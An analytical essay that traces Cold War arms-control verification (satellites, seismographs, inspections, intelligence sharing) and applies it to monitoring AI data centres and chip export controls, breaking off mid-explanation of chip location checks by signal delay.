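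By early 1993, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. In a closed meeting that February, the United States showed the agency's board satellite photographs of a site where North Korea appeared to have hidden nuclear waste, and the board demanded access to it. The photographs persuaded governments that might have doubted the same claim at an American press conference, partly because the inspectors' own samples pointed the same way. But North Korea refused access and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

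A third party can also detect a false accusation. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States had given the agency the documents, and its experts quickly found the mistakes in them. The Security Council members who heard Colin Powell's presentation could not examine his evidence in the same way.

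Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that the remedy has drawbacks. States with intelligence gain quiet influence over what the organisation investigates, because they choose what to share and can withhold evidence against friendly governments. Secrecy also conflicts with the openness such organisations are supposed to stand for. A government can fairly object to being accused on evidence it isn't allowed to see, and members can fairly object to being asked to vote on it.

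Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, thinks that sharing intelligence with international bodies is critical to effective verification, even though it creates risks for both those bodies and the intelligence agencies. The agencies risk leaks, and the international bodies risk their reputation for independence. United Nations inspectors in Iraq faced this second risk in 1999, when newspapers reported that American intelligence had used their operation to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

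This solution would be hard to use under the test-ban treaty, because the states on its Executive Council, not the secretariat, judge the evidence behind an inspection request.

### Private challenges, blurred pictures and open data

A government can avoid the problem by complaining in private, as Washington and Moscow did with some success in Geneva in the 1970s, but it still has to decide what to show the other side. In 1961 a State Department official proposed showing Soviet officials some American intelligence, including a CORONA photograph. A CIA security officer predicted "grievous damage to our collection efforts". Richelson calls the officer's reasoning circular because its only support was a list of past efforts to keep the photographs secret. A private challenge also leaves allies and legislators uninformed about what the government has found, and it achieves little when the other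 side has decided to keep the weapon, as Russia's five years of denials about the 9M729 show.

Blurring a photograph before release hides how much detail the camera can capture, and the blurred image can still show a large violation. Stevenson's audience did not need to read the serial numbers on the missile trailers. But if the evidence is a small detail, such as the length of a missile's fuel tank, an image blurred enough to publish may no longer show it. Governments also misjudge what a picture reveals. In August 2019 President Trump posted a sharp photograph of a damaged Iranian launch pad. Amateur satellite trackers used the angle of view to work out which American satellite had taken it, and analysts used the photograph to estimate how much detail the camera could resolve.

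Open data avoid this problem because the accuser reveals no secrets and the audience doesn't have to trust the accuser. In the 1980s, academic seismologists used public records to show that the American charges about Soviet test yields were probably wrong. In 2026, NORSAR and CSIS could examine the claim against China within weeks, once Washington had said when and where to look. NASA's open satellite was supposed to work in roughly this way. This approach fails when only the secret sensor is good enough, as may be true of the 2020 event. A government planning a small underground test can also study the same seismograms and commercial photographs beforehand to work out what they are likely to miss.

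## Why some kinds of surveillance were accepted and others refused

By 1992 Moscow had accepted every method in the table below at some point, though it had resisted some for more than thirty years. The table shows Soviet positions, and Russian ones after 1991, because Moscow objected more often than Washington.

| Method | Moscow's response | Terms of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Photographic satellites | Sought a ban in 1962–63, then tolerated them; promised non-interference in 1972 | The promise covers lawful treaty checks and does not mention satellites |
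| Distant seismographs | Argued in 1962 that they were enough to police a test ban | The 1963 treaty relied on them silently; the 1974 treaty protected them |
| Telemetry interception | Encrypted more data in the 1970s; accepted limits on encryption in 1979 | SALT II required only data needed for verification; START I (1991) required nearly all of it |
| Aircraft overflight | Refused in 1955 and shot down a U-2 in 1960; accepted in the 1992 Open Skies Treaty | Unarmed flights, with quotas and advance notice |
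| Sealed seismic stations | Offered three in 1962 and ten in 1978, but installed none | The 1990 protocol instead let visitors record large tests at three named stations |
| On-site inspection | Offered two or three visits a year in the early 1960s; accepted extensive inspection in 1987 | Listed sites, quotas and limits on what inspectors could see |

The United States and Russia have since left the Open Skies Treaty. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* describes it as one of several abandoned agreements.

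The Soviet Union could accept satellites and distant seismographs by leaving them alone, but accepting inspectors and sealed monitoring stations meant letting them into the country. Most explanations account well for one kind of acceptance and poorly for the other.

### Capability, cost and silence

A common explanation, which Sislin and Caddell favour, is that both countries accepted satellites because each wanted to use them. Muszyński-Sulima similarly explains that Moscow refused Open Skies because it had less to gain from the flights than Washington, as the KGB could already get inside American institutions. But Moscow also had less to gain from satellites, for the same reason, and still accepted them. And either side could send inspectors as easily as the other, yet inspection did not become acceptable until the late 1980s.

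How hard each kind of surveillance was to stop explains more. A 1950 RAND report, which Gallagher and Steinbruner describe, predicted that satellites would at first fly too high to shoot down, leaving Soviet leaders to choose among protests, attacks on ground stations and total war. Nobody can block a seismic wave. A government can encrypt telemetry fairly easily, though, and can turn an inspector away more easily still. Moscow came to accept the methods in roughly this order, starting with those that were hardest to stop.

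It also explains why Moscow protested against the American camera balloons of 1956, even though they carried nobody and Khrushchev later said he minded only craft with people in them. Muszyński-Sulima reports that the balloons sank low enough at dusk for Soviet fighters to reach them, and that the Americans recovered only 54 of 516.

The difficulty of blocking surveillance cannot explain why Moscow let inspectors in after 1987, when it could have refused them as easily as ever. It also explains less about why Moscow tolerated satellites once it began testing an interceptor in 1968. *Satellite Reconnaissance* (Steinberg 1983) emphasizes informal bargaining, in which governments reach an understanding through restraint and signals instead of a written text. According to Gallagher and Steinbruner, Steinberg thought early Soviet threats to shoot down satellites were credible because a Soviet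 missile had hit a U-2. If the threats were credible, Moscow was choosing to hold back. But the U-2 is weak evidence, since CORONA satellites flew far higher, and American intelligence analysts had given the possibility of a satellite shootdown little weight in 1958.

Informal bargaining fits the years around 1970 better. The United States signalled that it would keep its anti-satellite work small as long as the Soviet Union did the same, and the Nixon administration cut some of its research. When Soviet tests stopped in 1971, Washington took this as restraint in return. But American officials might have held back anyway, because they had concluded that the Soviet interceptor posed no immediate threat and that a nuclear explosion in orbit would damage American satellites too.

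In *The Long Peace* (1987), the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the result a "reconnaissance satellite regime". According to an essay on E-International Relations, he argued that the superpowers tacitly consented to watch each other from above, and that what they learned helped to keep the peace. That benefit gave both governments a reason to keep the arrangement once they had it. But it should also have made aircraft and inspectors acceptable, and Khrushchev rejected almost exactly this argument when Eisenhower made it for Open Skies. Gaddis also wrote before the US government declassified its early satellite programmes in 1995.

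Silence about surveillance may have helped Moscow save face, as American officials had argued since 1962. *Spying from Space*, a study of satellites and interstate disputes, calls satellite reconnaissance "public" espionage because it largely works even when the target knows about it, so silence was useful mainly for protecting reputations. But Soviet acceptance hardly depended on it. Washington announced a Soviet underground test on the day it happened in 1962, and that spring Moscow was still praising national seismographs. Moscow also continued to tolerate satellites after Carter admitted in 1978 that the United States used them for spying.

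Both sides may also have accepted surveillance because they wanted to limit weapons. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that the Nixon administration sought the ABM Treaty for disarmament, stability and advantage at once, so two rivals can want the same limit for different reasons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) doubts that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical. The explanation that both sides wanted limits fits 1955, if Evangelista was right that Washington did not want an agreement. It fails for satellites and seismographs, which Moscow tolerated years before any treaty limited missiles. It can also become circular, because the best evidence that a government wanted a limit is often that it signed one.

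### A model of transparency and security

A method might also be acceptable when it reveals compliance and little else. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. It has two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it. They repeat the following round:

1. The monitoring state either takes a costly step, such as attacking or building up its own forces, or offers a division of whatever the two states are disputing.
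2. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest secretly in arms. Investing costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*.
4. If it has invested, the monitoring state detects this with probability *τ*, which is higher when the other state is open.

Once the new arms exist, everyone knows about them and the monitoring state has to make better offers. Without a deal, the arming state therefore stays closed and invests, and its rival may respond with war or an arms race. Under a deal, it stays unarmed in return for better offers now. It will keep its word if

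*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *S* is the value the deal saves by avoiding arming or conflict, *G* is how much better off the arming state would be with the new weapons than if its rival caught and punished it, and *δ*, a number below 1, is the weight each state gives to the next round. The left side is what a state that cheats can expect to lose, given that its rival finds out if the investment succeeds or if monitoring detects a failed one. The right side is what the cheating state can expect to gain, minus the cost.

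Suppose, with invented numbers, that *δ* is 0.9, *λ* and *k* are both 0.1, *S* is 0.53 and *G* is 3. The deal holds if monitoring has at least a 29 per cent chance of detecting cheating in each round. If *G* rises to 4, the minimum rises to about 50 per cent. Imperfect monitoring can therefore be enough, but it has to improve as cheating becomes more tempting.

If satellites and other outside sensors reach the required level, the states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. If not, the arming state has to open up, and a further condition applies:

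1 + *δW* − *k* + *δ*[*λN* + (1 − *λ*)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*)

*W* is what the monitoring state could get by turning on its rival while the rival is open to monitoring. *N* is the arming state's position once it has the new weapons, and *V* is its position with no deal. The right side is the total value the two states have to share. The left side is the sum of what the monitor could get by exploiting what it has learned and what the other state could get by shutting the monitors out and arming. If this sum is greater than the total, no division can satisfy both states.

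*W* rises as inspectors see more, so the first condition sets a minimum level of openness and the second sets a maximum. An open deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, there would be no maximum, and the model implies that the states could always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

### Testing the model

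In the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman cite a 1951 CIA estimate which found that more thorough inspection would reduce Soviet concealment but increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US". They also point to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, in which Moscow accepted on-site inspection. Moscow had few secrets to lose in Antarctica, which suggests that it objected elsewhere to what inspectors would see, not to inspection in principle.

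The INF Treaty also partly fits the model. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the Votkinsk factory gate that could measure a missile's second stage, which was enough to tell a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25 without opening the canister. The scans revealed little beyond what the Americans needed to know. The Soviet side took this restriction seriously and later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

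But Soviet leaders had come to judge their military's secrets differently, though the secrets themselves had not changed much. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, warned that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the poor state of Soviet divisions. The political leaders overruled him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that the opponents had mostly been trying to hide weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman treat this as a reassessment of the trade-off, which is reasonable, but their model cannot predict when leaders will reassess. And if the model depends on how severe leaders think the trade-off is, an analyst can easily conclude after the fact that they thought it mild whenever they signed.

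In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic political uncertainty, caused by leadership changes or unrest, can lead states that expected deception to take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. That would help explain why inspection became acceptable under Gorbachev, but not why earlier changes of Soviet leader had no such effect.

The sealed seismic stations are harder for the model to explain. They would have revealed little beyond compliance, so the trade-off should have been mild. In 1963 the stations came in a package with human inspectors, which may explain the failure. But by 1980 the dispute was mainly about how many stations Britain would host and who would make the equipment. An American paper of 1963, which Coe and Vaynman quote, may partly explain the difficulty. It identified a secondary Soviet objection to any authority on Soviet soil that Moscow did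 not control, and even a harmless instrument could raise that objection.

The model does not explain why Moscow tolerated satellites either, even though they helped American planners choose targets. It takes outside monitoring as given, and the watched state never decides whether to shoot the satellite down. The model also does not easily explain why underground testing continued for decades after seismologists had learned to detect all but small explosions. In the model, both states always gain from avoiding the cost of arms, but weapons laboratories and generals who wanted to keep testing did not see that as a gain.

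### Telling weapons from civilian technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines two factors that could make the trade-off worse for some technologies than for others. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, based on a technology's physical form, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. If the two uses look alike, a monitor needs to see more. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. An inspector of a widely used technology is likely to learn about many other things.

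| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Few obstacles, as with long-range missiles after about 1970 | Outside monitoring or restricted visits, as with warships |
| Hard to distinguish | Narrow limits with intrusive inspection, as with nuclear material | Usually no workable agreement, as with drones and cyber weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right cell a "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it. They also place anti-satellite weapons there from the 1970s onward, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections risked disclosing too much. This is good evidence that officials recognized both problems, but weaker evidence that the problems prevented a ban, since officials who wanted the weapon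 had an incentive to cite them.

The two theories give different reasons why talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 and SALT I succeeded. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, but CORONA satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, so their launch alone cannot be the reason. Better coverage and a switch from limiting missiles to limiting launchers are more plausible reasons. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles themselves became easier to recognize. American analysts wrote in 1962 that the Soviet space and missile programmes shared rockets and launch sites. By 1971 the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so analysts could easily tell them apart. The balance of forces had also changed. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind. These changes all came in the same few years, so comparing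 the two negotiations cannot show which change mattered most.

Vaynman and Volpe's theory is better at explaining which weapons states can agree to limit than which sensors they will tolerate. CORONA satellites and U-2 planes photographed the same missile sites, so the missiles can't explain why Moscow accepted the satellites but shot down the U-2. The theory's main distinction, between military and civilian technology, also doesn't address the problem that troubled negotiators most often, which was telling one weapon from another. They had to distinguish single warheads from MIRVs, air-defence missiles from ABMs, and the SS-20 from the SS-25, all of which were plainly military.

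### How much verification is enough

Nancy Gallagher, in a history of nuclear verification, argues that no instrument can settle what counts as "adequate". *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates this with the test-ban talks of 1963. Khrushchev's figure of three inspections and Washington's figure of seven were both political judgments about how much doubt to accept, rather than results of seismic measurement. Opponents of a ban also chose generous assumptions about how easy decoupling would be, and treated any remaining chance of evasion as decisive.

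Coe and Vaynman think this overstates the role of domestic politics. If inspection carried no security risk, each government could accept whatever the other side's hawks demanded, and the argument over adequacy would end. That is a fair reply if the hawks sincerely want assurance, but not if they oppose the treaty itself, because they can raise the standard each time it is met. According to the appendix, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse.

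The INF talks support both accounts. The United States dropped its demand for "anytime, anywhere" inspections once the Soviet Union seemed likely to accept it. The American standard for adequate verification changed, as Gallagher would expect, and the reason was the security risk that Coe and Vaynman describe. Gallagher's argument is less useful for explaining what the watched state will accept, since the Soviet Union would have objected to U-2 flights whatever verification the United States considered adequate.

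### What one rivalry can support

The six cases in the table provide far fewer than six independent tests of any explanation. All six come from the same two governments, and Moscow accepted inspectors, foreign-monitored seismic stations and overflights within five years, during the political upheaval that began under Gorbachev. An explanation that fits one of those decisions will probably fit the others, even if it is wrong.

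Coe and Vaynman therefore look beyond the Cold War. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspectors, because spies and newspapers could easily spot a battleship under construction. Britain refused inspection of its land and air forces partly because inspections would reveal their weakness, "the nakedness of the land", to France, which was counting on British help. In Iraq in the 1990s, inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes. That office also protected Hussein himself, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. He obstructed the inspectors even though Iraq had suspended those programmes by 1996, so refusing inspection is poor evidence that a state is hiding something forbidden.

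These cases make it more believable that the trade-off is a general problem. Coe and Vaynman studied only three settings, although they note that the arms races in their study account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries. Vaynman and Volpe use a larger sample of 24 technologies and 29 episodes, but only two episodes fall in the category where they expect agreement to be easiest, and both are from the Cold War space and missile programmes.

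A study in War on the Rocks that looked beyond the US–Russian record found that arms control is possible when relations are tense as well as when they are good. The Cold War cases disprove some sweeping claims, such as that rivals never tolerate surveillance or that they always accept a harmless sensor. But the cases are too few, and too closely linked, to estimate how likely another pair of rivals would be to reach the same arrangements.

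## Watching AI data centres from outside

Training a large AI model requires thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, which the owner has to remove. A large data centre therefore needs a big power supply and a lot of cooling equipment, and much of this stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

### Traces in photographs and records

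The research organisation Epoch AI tracks AI data centres from public sources. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Free satellite images with ten-metre pixels show when builders clear the land and put up the walls. To count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts need images with pixels of about 30 centimetres, which they buy from commercial operators. Infrared cameras may also pick up the heat from a data centre.

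Data centres leave traces in records too. Backup generators pollute the air, so American owners normally need a permit for them, and the application often gives their number and size. Customs and bank records can reveal large purchases of chips.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of checking compliance with an AI agreement into three groups, by whose cooperation each needs.

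| Group | Methods | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Little or none |
| Access-dependent | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | The suspected state must admit inspectors |
| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking, automatic reports from chips | Chip-making countries must agree on rules for the hardware |

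Wasil and colleagues' groups of verification methods roughly match the satellites, inspectors and sealed instruments of the Cold War. But they use "national technical means" more broadly than arms-control treaties do, because they include whistleblowers as well as sensors.

They also suggest how a government might evade each method. It could put a data centre underground, pump its heat into a lake or the sea, or build it inside a power station, where the extra electricity use would be less obvious. Chips made domestically would not appear in customs data.

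### Finding undeclared sites

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concluded that satellites can show a data centre's rough scale and help check whether a country has declared all its sites. But the researchers did not think a state's own intelligence could verify rules about what the chips compute, although it had been enough for some nuclear agreements.

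Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, asked how small a site can be before outsiders are likely to miss it. They measured size in H100s, a unit named after an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

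Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts. Their main evidence is a test of an image classifier, which recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. This is a very small sample, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

The figure also holds only if nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a government hiding a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although they thought the larger one would be difficult to hide. Sales records put an upper limit on the number of hidden chips. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expected further work to leave around a million unaccounted for, which is still enough to fill one of the world's largest data centres.

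Electricity records could narrow the search. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, points out that governments can share such data more readily than other intelligence. That would make it easier to accuse a country without relying on secret evidence. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power day and night, so an unusual load can identify a site to investigate but can't prove that it is an AI data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes a similar point about satellite and infrared images, which it considers especially useful when combined with inspections of suspicious sites.

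### From 100 megawatts to a training run

Suppose that analysts photograph a site in China, count its fans and conclude that it can draw 100 megawatts. They can estimate its computing capacity in four steps:

1. **Power for the computers.** Cooling and other overheads use part of the supply. Epoch AI divides the total by 1.2 or 1.4, depending on the owner. Dividing by 1.3 leaves 77 megawatts. Epoch AI expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80 per cent of the time.
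2. **Number of chips.** According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment with the capacity of 81,000 H100s. At that ratio, 77 megawatts gives the equivalent of 37,000. But a satellite cannot see which chips are inside. Epoch AI's projection for a planned building at Horinger implies that 77 megawatts would run about 43,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, equal to only 21,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the needs of 5,000 H100s at about 6 megawatts, so the site could instead hold some 64,000 real H100s.
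3. **Peak computation.** An H100 can perform at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, and 90 days contain 7.776 million seconds. For 37,000 H100s, multiplying the three numbers gives 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations.
4. **Actual computation.** Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. If they average 35 per cent of their peak, which is an assumption, the total is 2 × 10²⁶. The range below assumes 20 to 50 per cent.

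| Quantity | Central estimate | Range if every error so far points the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computers | 77 megawatts | 55 to 108 |
| Capacity in H100s | 37,000 | 15,000 to 90,000 |
| Peak operations in 90 days | 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ to 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Likely operations in 90 days | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ to 6.9 × 10²⁶ |

The highest final figure is 15 times the lowest. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and the estimate is more likely to be wrong by a factor of about two in either direction. Newer Nvidia chips, which do more computation with the same power, would raise the highest figure.

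Whether this matters depends on the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals to ban training runs above a fixed number of operations. One sets the limit at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The whole range in the last row is above the two lower limits and below 10²⁷, so even a poor estimate shows which limits this site could break in 90 days.

Small sites are a bigger problem. At the same ratios, a half-megawatt site could reach 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, and a 5-megawatt site could reach 10²⁵. Both are smaller than satellites can reliably detect. Reaching 10²⁷ in 90 days would take a site of about 500 megawatts, which would be very hard to hide.

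Negotiators could therefore choose a high limit because satellites can check it, much as negotiators in 1972 chose to count launchers. But the limit would have to fall over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs a 500-megawatt site today would need only a 10-megawatt site in less than four years, even if chips did not improve.

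### What a photograph of the building leaves out

A data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. Scher and Thiergart doubt that even measurements of the chips' power use would reliably distinguish the two if the operator wanted to mislead inspectors. Checking compliance with a rule that limits training but allows the use of existing models would therefore require other evidence.

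Satellites also cannot show who is using the chips. AI companies rent computing capacity from cloud companies, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for a particular site is often secret. A company could therefore break a limit by using chips that belong to someone else.

A developer could also split one training run among several sites. In February 2025 the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that Google DeepMind had cut the communication needed for this kind of training about a hundredfold, and noted that much AI policy assumes regulators can focus on large data centres. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s spread over 20 sites, each with 5,000 chips and drawing about 6 megawatts. Even if the split made the run 30 per cent more expensive, a government determined to cheat could afford it. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory, though they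 would watch buildings as well.

Missile silos are easier to count from outside than computing capacity in data centres. A silo has one purpose, and under the 1972 agreement it counted as one launcher whatever was inside. Silos are also distinctive enough for outsiders to find, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York describes how a researcher publicly identified a Chinese silo field near Hami in July 2021. A data centre has many lawful uses, and its owner can replace the chips without changing the roof. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, while the largest power capacity has doubled every ten. A treaty limit on megawatts would be easier to check than a limit on computing capacity, but it would allow more computation every year.

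### Public tracking in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database that covered 13 large American sites when it opened in November 2025. Epoch AI estimated that these sites held about 15 per cent of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide, as quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent of that capacity. The estimate for 3 December was 46 per cent, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent.

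Epoch AI has studied the Horinger site in China from outside. It judged that buildings there had started operating when coloured smears appeared over the cooling fans, a sign that the fans were spinning. It also looked for parked cars outside and water vapour above the towers. It estimated the site's capacity at 7 per cent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

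The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published in 2026, checked companies' statements against satellite photographs. In April 2025, the developer of a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. A photograph from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was still going up in August. Epoch AI's estimates for the first Colossus site, in Memphis, ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300.

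These successes mostly involved sites that analysts already knew about. According to the federation's study, finding even a very large data centre without a tip may not be feasible, because the buildings can look ordinary. Epoch AI usually starts from news reports, company announcements, social media posts or existing databases. It can also misread what it finds. It once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building. Some Amazon buildings that can hold tens of thousands of chips have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

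Official use is harder to document because intelligence agencies, which presumably photograph foreign data centres with better cameras, don't publish the results. Private firms also supply this kind of information. Erwin (2025), in *New report details China’s push to dominate artificial intelligence*, describes a report in which the intelligence firm Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project counted more than 250 AI data centres built or announced in China. In its study, the federation urges governments and international organisations to use satellite images in their own assessments, as the International Atomic Energy Agency already does for nuclear sites.

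The company xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines in Memphis, but aerial photographs from a flight commissioned in the spring of 2025 showed 35. The photographs led xAI to begin removing the extra turbines after residents complained. They were useful because they could be compared with a permit. No international agreement yet sets a comparable limit for data centres.

### How far outside observation can go without consent

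Satellite monitoring needs no new permission. Governments have tolerated photography from orbit since the 1960s, and anyone can now buy satellite images. A government that accuses another of building an undeclared site could cite a commercial image without revealing what its spy satellites can do.

But this argument covers only some of the sources analysts use. Aircraft need access to a country's airspace, and electricity records usually need help from its power companies. Building permits are far easier to find in much of the United States than in many other countries. China can therefore learn more from public records about American data centres than the United States can about Chinese ones. Moscow had a similar advantage when it rejected Open Skies in 1955.

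China also remains free to hide its sites. It has never belonged to a treaty in force that protects national technical means, and the old bans on concealment covered only weapons. If American officials began to base accusations on counts of cooling fans, a Chinese operator could lawfully screen the fans from view. Wasil and colleagues suggest commitments like those in START to exchange data and not to interfere with remote sensing. Promising to leave cooling and power equipment uncovered would be a much smaller concession for China than accepting inspections, because it would reveal nothing about the models or code inside. China would still have to agree, and the promise would not help with sites too small to stand out.

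## Chip export controls and monitors built into chips

Satellite photographs cannot show which chips a data centre contains or who is using them. The US government wants to know both so that it can keep the best chips from China, not so that it can verify an agreement. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it is now adding ways to find out where chips go after a sale.

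### American rules in late 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of chips above certain performance levels, under rules that have changed often. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. President Trump then relaxed the controls on the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, and put a 25 per cent tariff on it, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). By December 2026 the US government was still deciding on H200 sales to China case by case, but Nvidia had stopped making them. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in one quarter from selling less advanced chips there, Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

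Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries' data centres, without bringing the chips into China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second and scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

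That is less than a tenth of the size satellites can reliably detect, so officials will have to enforce the rule from records. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centres and exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers. Sites count together towards the threshold only if linked, so a Chinese company that rented smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres might stay below it. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The commerce secretary considers these countries a "higher-than-normal risk" for diversion.

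The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the best American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Neither statement mentions a future agreement with China.

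### Catching smuggled chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with its chips into China. The Justice Department has investigated alleged smuggling rings that moved more than $160 million worth of them. In 2025 American officials reportedly hid trackers in some shipments of servers to find out where they went.

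The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would make such checks routine. It would require the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking exported advanced AI chips, either by location or through inventories. The draft allows several methods, including facility inspections, written statements by companies and signals from the chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives never put this in writing.

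The bill was not yet law in early December. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. One of the other measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China, for at least 18 months, of chips as powerful as Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200. The other would restrict sales of chip-making machines.

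Nvidia announced on 30 November that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for proving a chip's identity and location. It did not say when the requirement would begin. The Commerce Department uses the tool's records in audits, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips, or about one in 200 of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that analysts have counted.

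### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

Fleet Intelligence relies partly on communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). In general, a secure check of this kind works as follows:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
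3. The server confirms with the matching public key that the right chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance from the server, *d*, has an upper limit:

*d* ≤ *ct*/2

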